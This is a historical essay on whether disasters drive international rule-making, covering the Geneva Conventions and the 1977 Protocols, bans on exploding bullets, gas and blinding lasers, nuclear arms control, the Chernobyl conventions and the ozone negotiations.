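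Burra (2026), in *The adoption of the 1949 Geneva Conventions*, traces how the wording on colonial wars changed between drafts. The government experts of 1947 proposed to apply the principles of the Convention to civil war "in any part of the home or colonial territory" of a state, if the other side did the same. The draft that the ICRC took to Stockholm in 1948 named "colonial conflicts". The Stockholm conference removed the phrase after objections from Western states, and it was never restored.

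At Geneva, Britain and France opposed any binding rule on internal conflict. They warned that it would encourage rebellion, but few delegations believed them. The Soviet Union and its allies supported the rule and publicly attacked the two empires as inhumane. British and French diplomats knew that this was hypocritical, but they were isolated, and journalists were watching. In *Forum Isolation* (2018), Mantilla attributes both countries' change of sides to this embarrassment.

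After changing sides, they took over the drafting and helped to write a text that humanitarians could welcome. They deliberately left out a definition of the conflicts to which it applied, so governments could later describe an uprising as a disturbance or as terrorism and deny that the article covered it, as Britain did in Kenya and Aden and France did in Algeria. The shaming produced a rule, and it also explains why the rule was easy to avoid.

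Shaming cannot fully explain why the article survived, however. Late in the conference General Oung, the delegate of newly independent Burma, wanted to delete the whole article, and the delegates voted on this in a secret ballot. The Dutch and the Canadians voted to delete it, and van Dijk thinks several others probably did too. Because the ballot was secret, delegations could not be shamed for their votes, so enough governments must have wanted the article, or not minded it, for their own reasons.

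### Bombing and the wait until 1977

Bombing killed several hundred thousand civilians in the Second World War, and the Fourth Convention hardly regulates bombing. States may set up hospital and safety zones and must not attack civilian hospitals, but the treaty does not specify which parts of a city a commander may bomb. Military doctors and lawyers had developed the idea of hospital and safety zones at Monaco in 1934.

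A commission of lawyers and military experts had already drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1923, but no government had adopted them as a treaty. The jurists the ICRC consulted in the early 1930s were pessimistic and thought only a complete ban on air warfare would protect civilians. After 1945 Pictet wanted to try again. He feared that the Nuremberg judges' silence about the bombing of cities would suggest that it was acceptable. Huber and other senior colleagues expected fierce resistance from Britain and the United States, and the ICRC postponed the subject. To keep the two powers from walking out, the Swiss government then assured them that it would not raise matters they considered political.

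The same reluctance kept nuclear weapons out of the treaties. Four years after Hiroshima, the United States did not want a humanitarian conference to discuss them, and a strict rule on bombing would have raised the issue immediately. Van Dijk reports that women publicly criticised the male delegates for failing to outlaw nuclear war, but the criticism did not change the outcome.

Mantilla's *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules* follows the story through the next three decades. The ICRC made new proposals in the 1950s, and an Anglo-American group worked behind the scenes to defeat them. As late as 1965 the US State Department told its delegates to oppose any Red Cross resolution that limited American freedom of action in Vietnam.

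Decolonisation had raised former colonies' share of United Nations membership to 45.5 per cent by 1967, and many of them had recently been bombed. At a UN human rights conference in Tehran in 1968, the Irish lawyer Seán MacBride persuaded India and a deliberately mixed group of states to sponsor a resolution calling for new rules. It passed by 67 votes to none, with two abstentions. The General Assembly passed its own resolution unanimously in December. American and British officials disliked both resolutions but did not want to be seen voting against them. By 1970 the British thought the movement too strong to avoid.

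Four years of formal negotiations began in Geneva in 1974 and led to two Additional Protocols in 1977, one on international conflicts and one on civil wars. Protocol I made three principles binding on the states that ratified it:

- **Distinction:** attackers must aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians.
- **Proportionality:** the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
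- **Precaution:** attackers must take steps to avoid harming civilians.

Protocol I also classed wars against colonial rule as international conflicts, which gave newly independent states the recognition they had failed to get in 1949.

Western governments resisted some of the stricter rules. In the preparatory talks, British officials had proposed replacing "never" with "not" in the rule against attacking civilians, and adding the word "intentionally" to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The Soviet Union had publicly supported strict rules, but once negotiations began it offered to work privately with the Americans on a compromise that both armies could accept. The resulting text leaves much to judgement, such as the requirement that a commander do everything "feasible" to check a target. Even with these hedges, the United States signed Protocol I but has never ratified it. When they signed,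 the United States and Britain also declared that the new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons.

The Vietnam War only partly explains the Protocols. Mantilla accepts that it made the Americans more willing to negotiate, but he found in the archives that their main concern was their own prisoners, whom North Vietnam refused to treat as prisoners of war. He found no evidence that outrage over the massacre of villagers at My Lai directly changed officials' minds about protecting civilians. In 1972 the US Army's chief lawyer was still saying that it was "virtually impossible" to tell civilians from combatants in war. Vietnam and Algeria gave the new majority its arguments and much of its anger. But people had also been horrified by bombing in 1945, and no rule followed, because the states that had done most of the bombing controlled the agenda.

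### What the war supplied and what had to be ready

The table sets what existed before September 1939 beside what governments agreed in 1949.

| Subject | Before the war | In 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Wounded soldiers, and war at sea | Binding treaties, with expert work on revising both | Revised treaties |
| Prisoners of war | Binding treaty of 1929 | A longer and stronger treaty |
| Civilians in enemy hands | Tokyo draft, with a conference due in 1940 | A treaty that went well beyond the draft |
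| Civil wars | A Red Cross resolution of 1921 | One short article with no definition of its scope |
| Bombing of cities | Unadopted rules of 1923 | Optional safety zones |
| People persecuted by their own government | No draft | No protection in wars between states |

Subjects that already had a treaty or an advanced draft did best, partly because a working text saves years of argument and partly because governments were already used to the idea. The ICRC had taken more than a decade to get from its first study of civilians to the Tokyo draft, and another five years to get a date for a conference. After February 1945, it took just over four years to get a signed treaty of 159 articles. Only the urgency of the war explains the faster pace.

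France is the clearest evidence that the war changed what a government wanted. In the 1920s it had been the main obstacle to a convention on civilians. By 1949, after four years of German occupation, French delegates were pressing for a more ambitious text than the British and Americans would accept. One of them, Georges Cahen-Salvador, worked the idea of individual rights into the drafts. Other delegates had led resistance movements or survived Nazi persecution, and their experience let them speak about hostages and camps with an authority that Pictet's team could not have supplied through preparation.

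The experience of persecution and colonial rule did not always shape the Conventions. The World Jewish Congress asked the Stockholm conference to apply the rules even to small internal conflicts and emergencies, which would have covered much of the persecution that Jews had suffered before 1939, but governments would not go that far. India and Burma had recently been under British rule, but the text did not reflect India's interest in colonial conflicts, and Burma opposed the article on civil war because its government was fighting rebels.

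The bombing of cities had done terrible harm and proposed rules to restrict it already existed, but this was not enough to produce binding limits in 1949. The Fourth Convention is strictest about hostages, deportation and collective punishment, which the delegates associated with the defeated powers, whereas the British and Americans had bombed cities themselves and expected to do it again.

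## Exploding bullets, poison gas and blinding lasers

Governments have mostly agreed the limits on weapons in Hague law one weapon at a time, banning some weapons before they had done much harm and others afterwards. This makes weapons a good test of whether law needs a disaster. With poison gas, governments did both, banning gas shells in 1899 and the use of any gas in 1925, after the First World War.

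### The bullet that Russia invented and wanted banned

In 1863 the Russian army developed a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had modified the bullet to explode on soft targets as well, including the human body. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, the Russian government did not want to use such a bullet or let another country take advantage of it. Prussia, Austria and Switzerland were among the states that also had exploding bullets, and in May 1868 Tsar Alexander II proposed that all states give them up.

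Russia hoped to settle the matter by letter. Prussia asked for a wider discussion of inhumane weapons, possibly because Bismarck wanted to defeat the proposal by overloading it. A wider discussion alarmed the British, who had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on industry to make up for it. Trobec (2026) reports in *Old Laws, New Bullets* that they also thought it unwise to regulate inventions nobody could foresee, an argument governments still use. When delegates of sixteen states met in St Petersburg that autumn, Britain and France would discuss only exploding bullets.

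The Russians wanted a partial ban, so that they could keep using exploding bullets against ammunition wagons. That meant either allowing only bullets that needed a hard target to explode, or giving exploding bullets only to selected soldiers who would promise not to fire them at men. Neither seemed realistic in battle, so the delegates chose a complete ban. The parties agreed not to use, in wars among themselves, "any projectile of a weight below 400 grammes" that was explosive or filled with inflammable material.

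The figure of 400 grams was arbitrary, chosen to separate rifle ammunition from artillery shells, which every army meant to keep. The distinction had some logic, because a shell explodes to hit several men, while a rifle bullet normally hits only one. An ordinary bullet is enough to put him out of the fight, and an exploding one only makes his wound worse.

The preamble of the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* turns this reasoning into a principle. It states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling men is enough for that. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", or make their death inevitable, exceed that aim and are contrary to the laws of humanity. Lawyers now call this the prohibition of unnecessary suffering. The International Court of Justice defined such suffering as harm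 "greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives", a passage quoted in *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury*. Because the test weighs suffering against military usefulness, a horrible weapon can pass if it is useful enough, and the principle works best against weapons that armies can do without.

Britain signed only after securing a clause that limited the ban to wars between the parties, and the ban lapsed if an outsider joined the fighting. The historian Scott Keefer, whom Trobec quotes, concludes that the agreement was made "without regard to the mass of humanity outside its protection". He thinks the tsar was reacting to the speed of military invention as much as to suffering, and the Russians did say they feared an expensive arms race. Keefer has a good case, since the Geneva Convention of 1864 contained no such clause.

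No disaster prompted the Declaration. British troops in India had used exploding bullets since 1863, mainly to judge distances, but no army had fired them at soldiers on a large scale. Some scholars suggest that Russia remembered its losses in the Crimean War, but that war had ended twelve years earlier.

Nineteen states eventually accepted the ban. Armies now routinely fire explosive projectiles weighing well under 400 grams, such as 20-millimetre cannon shells and small grenades, which violate the ban if it is read literally. Trobec argues that governments have reinterpreted the rule as warfare changed but have kept its core. That seems right for the case the drafters had in mind, since exploding bullets never became ordinary rifle ammunition.

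### Three declarations at The Hague

The Hague conference of 1899 failed to limit the size of armies but adopted three short declarations on weapons. Each cited the St Petersburg text in its preamble and bound its parties only in wars with one another. The delegates made them separate treaties because Britain would have refused a single document. Britain ratified none of them at first, and the United States accepted only the one on balloons.

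The delegates prohibited launching projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", but only for five years, because they expected more accurate airships soon. Sir John Ardagh, a British general and delegate, thought precise bombing might shorten sieges and save lives. According to the ICRC's *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?* (2019), inventors such as Orville Wright also hoped their machines would make war too costly to fight.

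The ban expired in September 1905. The 1907 renewal, printed in the UK Treaty Series (1910), was to last until the close of a Third Peace Conference. That conference never met, so the renewal is formally still in force, as lagen.nu points out. But France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join it. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and no longer wanted the limit, while Britain had come to support it because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, the first successful bombing from an aeroplane.

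Of the three weapons, only expanding bullets were already in use. In the 1890s armies adopted small-calibre bullets with a hard metal jacket, which usually made smaller and cleaner wounds than the old lead ones. *Bullets That Do Not Kill* (Abbenhuis, 2026) connects the later outcry to these "humanitarian" bullets. British soldiers on the Indian frontier complained that the new bullets did not stop a charging man. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, then produced bullets with the soft lead core exposed at the tip, so that they spread on impact. British troops also used expanding bullets in Sudan in 1898.

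The German surgeon Paul von Bruns had published alarming results from firing expanding bullets into animal carcasses. The British objected, with some justification, that he had used hunting ammunition of a different design. Ardagh hurt the British case more by arguing that a civilised soldier lies down when hit but a "savage" keeps coming. A Russian delegate told him that this argument was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban.

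Britain could have accepted the ban and gone on using the bullets in its colonies, since the declaration did not protect peoples who had not joined it. Its refusal makes more sense if the army also wanted the bullets for a European war, and Ardagh privately confirmed that this was why he opposed the ban. The other governments had interests too, because few armies except the British used the bullet and the rest gave up almost nothing by banning it. Chas concludes that ethics and military interest both shaped the prohibition.

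Britain went back to ordinary bullets during the Boer War, when using expanding ones would have been embarrassing. It joined the ban in August 1907, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907). Using expanding bullets in war is now a crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court. The United States never joined the declaration and regards such bullets as unlawful only if they are calculated to cause superfluous injury.

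The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* prohibited projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army yet had such a shell, and there was little debate. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to agree because nobody could show that an undeveloped weapon was inhumane. Anyone who proposes banning a weapon before it exists has to answer this objection.

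### Ypres

By 1915 the gas declaration bound all four armies fighting at Ypres, in Belgium. Germany, France and Belgium had ratified it in September 1900 and Britain had acceded in 1907, according to the list of parties in overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. On 22 April 1915 German troops opened thousands of steel cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into trenches held by French and Algerian soldiers.

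The attack evaded the wording of the 1899 declaration because the gas came from cylinders, not projectiles. German gunners had already exploited another gap by firing shells that combined an irritant with shrapnel or explosive, so that spreading gas was not their "sole" object. The English translation Britain published when it acceded omitted "sole", but the French original has *but unique* ("sole object"). Germany's position was still weak because the Hague Regulations on land war prohibited poison in general. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months after the attack, and within another year both sides were firing shells that plainly broke the declaration. By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the war and injured more than a million.

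So the 1899 ban failed to restrain anyone when it mattered. The political scientist Richard Price argues that it still had an effect, because governments had already set gas apart as a weapon that needed special justification. A comparison with artillery supports him. High explosive killed many more soldiers than gas, but nobody proposed a treaty to abolish it, which suggests that horror alone does not produce bans. Gas was also new, invisible and of limited military value once soldiers had masks. The effect of these differences cannot be completely separated from that of the earlier rule, but the rule probably helped.

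### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

After the war, governments tried several times to replace the 1899 wording. The 1919 peace treaty banned poison gas for Germany. A 1922 treaty drawn up in Washington would have banned its use among five naval powers, but it never took effect because France objected to a provision on submarines. In 1925, at a conference on the arms trade in Geneva, the American delegation proposed a ban on exporting gas for war. France suggested a protocol against using it, and Poland asked to add bacteriological weapons.

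The result was a treaty of about 350 words, which prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". It closed the gaps that the war had exposed in the 1899 wording, because it covers cylinders as well as shells and does not depend on the weapon's "sole object".

The protocol still allowed states to make, store and sell gas. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that many governments attached substantial reservations. Under the usual ones, the protocol would bind a state only towards other parties and would cease to apply if an enemy used gas first. Belgium, where the Ypres attack had taken place, made both, as did France and Britain. In practice, they had promised not to use gas first and had kept the right to hold stocks in case another state did. The United States signed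 the protocol, but the army's chemical branch, veterans and the chemical industry campaigned against it in the 1920s, and the country did not ratify it until 1975.

Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to the treaty. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. The main powers in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, but this is poor evidence that the treaty worked, because each side had stocks and feared retaliation.

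### Why the full ban took until 1993

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, 78 years after Ypres. It bans making, holding and transferring chemical weapons as well as using them, under any circumstances, and allows no reservations to its articles. States must declare their stocks and destroy them while international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch. The inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. A member state can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse.

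Part of the delay came from deterrence, because a government that relied on its own gas to deter an enemy's could not destroy its stocks until it was sure the enemy had done the same. That required inspections, which are intrusive because chlorine and many other ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. Governments banned biological weapons separately in 1972, partly because the United States had decided that they had little use on the battlefield. That treaty had no inspections, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001.

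Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983, and in March 1988 its air force gassed the town of Halabja, killing thousands of Kurdish civilians. The Soviet government accepted the principle of inspection on demand in 1987. In May 1991, soon after a war in which American troops had prepared for Iraqi gas attacks, President George H. W. Bush dropped his government's demand to keep a right to retaliate and a small reserve of chemical weapons.

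Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made seventeen agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. On this evidence, the end of the Cold War explains the date of the Convention better than Ypres does. The First World War gave governments a reason to condemn gas, and Iraq's attacks made the question urgent again, but neither could create the trust that inspection requires.

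The United States destroyed the last declared stocks of chemical weapons in 2023. The ban has not ended chemical warfare. The Syrian government used sarin in 2013, just before joining the Convention, and later used chlorine.

### Short rules and long ones

The delegates of 1899 had argued about how specific a ban should be. The Americans wanted to prohibit all bullets that caused excessive injury, since a ban on one design would be easy to get round. Others replied that "excessive" would mean something different to every government. The bans on gas are a test of both positions, because the 1899 rule was narrow and the 1925 rule was broad.

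Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, separates two kinds of imprecise wording. A vague term, such as "excessive injury", has unclear limits, so lawyers can reasonably disagree about what it covers. A general term, such as "other gases", covers a wide category, and a new invention usually falls within it without much argument. Canfil asked 450 national security lawyers to write advice on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology. He varied how precise the treaty was, how novel the technology was and whether the government asking for advice wanted a permissive answer. General wording made the lawyers more likely to read the treaty restrictively, even when the government wanted the opposite.

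He finds the same pattern in the history of gas. The protocol of 1925 covered new agents for five decades without amendment, while the Convention, which runs to more than 200 pages, had to be amended to deal with novichok, a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. He slightly overstates the contrast, because the Convention's basic definition already covered any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so novichok was illegal from the start. The amendment added it to the lists that determine what states must declare and inspectors can check.

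### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers could see that a laser might also blind enemy soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at a Red Cross conference in 1986 and raised it at the United Nations. They made no progress, partly because most governments thought the weapons were science fiction, as the ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck later recalled.

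The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Doctors, psychologists, lawyers and military specialists discussed what such a weapon would do to a person and whether existing law already prohibited it. They described the injury in detail before there were any victims. The blindness would be permanent and untreatable, with severe psychological effects. Campaigners could therefore argue that the weapon caused unnecessary suffering in the sense of the 1868 declaration. Supporters of the ban also pointed out that many states still executed criminals but none still blinded them.

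The campaign against blinding lasers had no laser disaster to point to, so in 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet, *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*, which recalled the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Early in 1995 two laser weapons that could be used against people came on the market, and this did more than any argument to convince ministries that the problem was real.

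The United States was the main obstacle, since it had its own research programme. Human Rights Watch lobbied against the programme in Washington, and in 1995, shortly before the decisive conference, the Defense Department cancelled it and backed a ban. The United States gave up fairly little by doing so, because lasers were valuable for aiming and measuring, but deliberately blinding an enemy soldier offered little that a rifle did not. American officials later made clear that their support did not extend to accidental injuries from lasers built for other purposes.

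Governments adopted the ban in Vienna on 13 October 1995 as a protocol to an existing convention on conventional weapons. It prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The second half closes the loophole that "sole object" had left in 1899. The protocol does not cover blindness caused incidentally by other military lasers or prohibit possession of blinding lasers. The Guide to Humanitarian Law counts 110 parties as of July 2024. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on any scale.

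### When early bans last

| Weapon | Harm before the ban | Ban | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding rifle bullets | Little | 1868, use between parties | Never became standard rifle ammunition |
| Bombs from balloons | Almost none | 1899, for five years | Lapsed in 1905; bombing began in 1911 |
| Gas shells | None | 1899, use between parties | Evaded, then broken, from 1915 |
| Expanding bullets | Colonial wars | 1899, use between parties | Britain joined in 1907; now a war crime |
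| Gas, any method | First World War | 1925, use only | Used in Ethiopia, China and Iran |
| Chemical weapons | Both of the above and Iraq's attacks | 1993, use and possession | Declared stocks destroyed by 2023 |
| Blinding lasers | None | 1995, use and transfer | No known large-scale use |

Armies gave up two of the four weapons that were banned before they had done much harm. They used the other two on a huge scale, mostly because those had more military value. Ardagh wrote in 1899 that the St Petersburg ban had survived because exploding bullets never became important to tactics. Trabucco similarly argues of more recent weapons that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

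But military value is hard to judge in advance, and a ban that states accept because a weapon seems useless is in danger as soon as somebody finds a use for it. The delegates of 1899 could agree on gas because few of them thought it essential, but sixteen years later the German army thought it might break the deadlock in the trenches.

Scholars who have compared exploding bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers are more optimistic about acting early. They agree that a ban is easiest when a weapon looks cruel and not very useful, but find that a weapon's expected usefulness sometimes helps. For example, Britain's rivals wanted to take away its expanding bullets, and Britain supported limits on aircraft to protect its navy. They also argue that an early ban has value even if it fails, because it gives later negotiators a principle and wording to build on. The ban on exploding bullets helped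 to produce the one on expanding bullets, and the gas declaration of 1899, though broken, provided a basis for the protocol of 1925.

This argument is convincing for bullets and fairly convincing for gas. It is harder to accept as a general rule, because the comparison covers only weapons that governments did regulate early and leaves out attempts that never produced a text. And if a ban that everyone broke counts as a foundation for later law, it is hard to say what would count as failure. Bombing is the worst case for the argument. The binding limits of 1977 came 78 years after the balloon declaration, as long as the gap between Ypres and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

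## Nuclear weapons, Chernobyl and the ozone layer

Outside the law of war, the size of a shock is a poor guide to whether binding rules will follow. In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people. Governments seriously discussed putting the whole technology under international control for the next year or so, but reached no agreement. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about thirty people in its first months and led to two treaties that year. The ozone hole that scientists reported in 1985 had killed nobody, and two years later governments signed what many people regard as the most successful environmental treaty.

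### The Baruch Plan

Some physicists wanted nuclear weapons under international control before any existed. Niels Bohr took the idea to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, and in March 1946 an American group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal turned it into a detailed plan. The group reasoned that power stations and bombs use the same materials, so inspectors visiting national plants might never notice a government diverting some. It therefore proposed an international authority that would control the raw materials and run every dangerous stage of the work, leaving nations only the harmless uses. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, the seizure would warn the others.

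Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and control settled afterwards. In December a UN commission approved the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

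Several of the 43 works that Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* try to explain why the Baruch Plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the start of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and manoeuvring within American politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The plan's terms support that conclusion, because the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb while the Soviets would have had to stop before learning how. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, so a fairer offer might have failed too.

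In Kingdon's terms, Hiroshima made the problem impossible to ignore and the proposal was ready, but the politics did not support it. Chesterman traces the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the bombings, but governments founded it only in 1957, after President Eisenhower's proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. The agency promotes peaceful uses and checks that they stay peaceful, which is far less than Acheson and Lilienthal proposed. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

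### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments came close to a war that neither wanted. Their messages sometimes took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

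The idea of a test ban predated the crisis. Fallout from an American test in the Pacific had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and public alarm grew in the following years. Talks began in 1958 but stuck on underground tests, which a cheating state might pass off as earthquakes. The Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the Americans wanted. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, Britain and the United States offered a draft that left out underground tests, so that each side could monitor the ban from outside the other's territory. The 1963 treaty left them out too. The crisis probably gave Kennedy and Khrushchev the will to settle, but diplomats had already drafted the text.

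The Option Space, an online publication on AI and geopolitics, suggests that the measures of 1963 provided a framework for later agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles in 1972. The connection is plausible but loose. The UN General Assembly had already called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and China's first test in 1964 gave both superpowers another reason to want one. The crisis had a more direct effect in Latin America, where five presidents declared in April 1963 that they were ready to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. A treaty to do so followed in 1967.

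Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the bomb from other countries. This also helps to explain why the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. The treaty is unequal. Five states may keep nuclear weapons but must negotiate towards disarmament, while the other members agree not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. Most countries joined anyway, in return for neighbours without bombs and access to civilian technology. So a treaty can lock in an advantage if the strongest rivals share it, whereas the Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to accept a weaker position than the United States.

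### Three reactor accidents

The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima make an unusually good comparison because the technology was broadly the same and the IAEA existed throughout.

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault and operators' mistakes partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, whose report prompted the American regulator to reform operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance, putting badly run companies under pressure from their peers.

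Other governments studied the accident but did not ask for new international law. According to The Option Space, France and the Netherlands sent observers, and the State Department passed American reports to countries considering nuclear power, such as Ireland and Venezuela. The IAEA reassessed its safety codes, which remained voluntary, and in 1982 began sending teams to review plants at their governments' invitation.

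On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material drifted across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation two days later. Under Swedish pressure, it then admitted the accident but played down its severity. Soviet officials gave a full account only in late August, at a meeting with the IAEA. In September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions. One requires a state to give prompt notice of an accident that could spread radioactive material across borders, and the other sets out how states can ask for help and provide it.

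In 1979 the law did not oblige governments to warn their neighbours of a nuclear accident either, but the Pennsylvania accident harmed nobody abroad, so other governments had little reason to notice the gap. The Chernobyl accident caused harm across borders, and once Moscow had admitted it, governments did not have to spend months arguing about whose reactor was to blame.

The IAEA made the speed possible. The Soviet Union was already a member, and it might well have stayed away from a conference called by Western governments to discuss a Soviet disaster. The agency also employed nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties. After Three Mile Island it had issued voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance, in 1984, and on reporting accidents that cross borders, in 1985. The drafters of the conventions could start from these texts, which experts from many countries had already discussed.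 The Option Space argues that governments probably would not have managed two binding conventions so quickly by any other route, and notes that the landmine ban treaty took fourteen months even with an unusually fast procedure.

The two conventions required little of states, and this probably mattered as much as the agency did. They did not set standards for reactors or make the Soviet Union pay for the damage. Every state with a nuclear neighbour gained from early warning, and promising to give it was easy. A binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants came only in 1994, and it was worded cautiously.

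Fukushima is a test of this explanation. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling at the Japanese plant, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, as Chernobyl had, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan. Much of the radioactive material blew out over the Pacific, and the worst contamination on land was in Japan. Governments also had less law left to make, since the conventions of 1986 and 1994 already existed. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required old plants to approach the safety of new ones. The United States and Russia opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration without legal force. The cause of the accident was clear, and an agency and a draft amendment already existed, but a binding rule would have been expensive for countries with many old reactors.

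### The ozone layer before the hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) do not burn or poison people, and by the 1970s manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

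Many people acted on Molina and Rowland's theory before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer. Consumers in North America and Scandinavia boycotted aerosol sprays, as Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025) recount in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, and countries including the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden then banned or restricted them. In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that it could "reasonably" expect to harm the stratosphere, without waiting for proof. World chlorofluorocarbon emissions stayed roughly level until 1984, because manufacturers made up for lost aerosol sales by promoting new uses, such as cleaning electronic parts. After that, emissions rose quickly.

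In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It covered research and monitoring but did not limit any chemical, which disappointed many of its supporters. But the conference also passed a resolution that let the UN Environment Programme begin negotiations on a protocol with controls. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that this was two months before anybody published the discovery of the ozone hole. Governments that joined the protocol talks had therefore already accepted that CFCs might need regulation.

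### Did the hole drive the negotiators?

In May 1985 three British scientists reported in *Nature* that ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 per cent lower each spring than it had been in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too hard to believe. Satellites had been passing over the same region, but their computers were programmed to discard readings that far below model predictions.

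Sources disagree about whether the ozone hole prompted the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, in which governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Andersen and colleagues, several of whom worked on the Protocol, describe it as a response to the hole, and *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, says the discovery spurred governments on. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, disagreed. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, he told the US Senate that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks, since it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Measurements showed no significant loss of ozone over the inhabited middle latitudes, and the models predicted none for at least twenty years at existing emissions. He called the treaty "preventive action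 on a global scale".

Benedick had a reason to present it this way, because he was urging senators to act on climate change before the evidence was complete. But an account by David Fahey, who flew into the ozone hole on a NASA aircraft in 1987, supports him on the science. Fahey told Scientific American (*How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb*) that there were still several competing theories of the hole's cause.

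The American government's decision also depended largely on other matters. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) publishes papers from a long cabinet dispute. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies questioned the science and opposed the second stage of the cuts. According to Benedick, some opponents claimed that hats and sunglasses would solve the problem. In May 1987 the president's economic advisers, who had been sceptical of regulation, calculated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths and that the benefits would be worth roughly a hundred times the cost. They calculated that a further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths.

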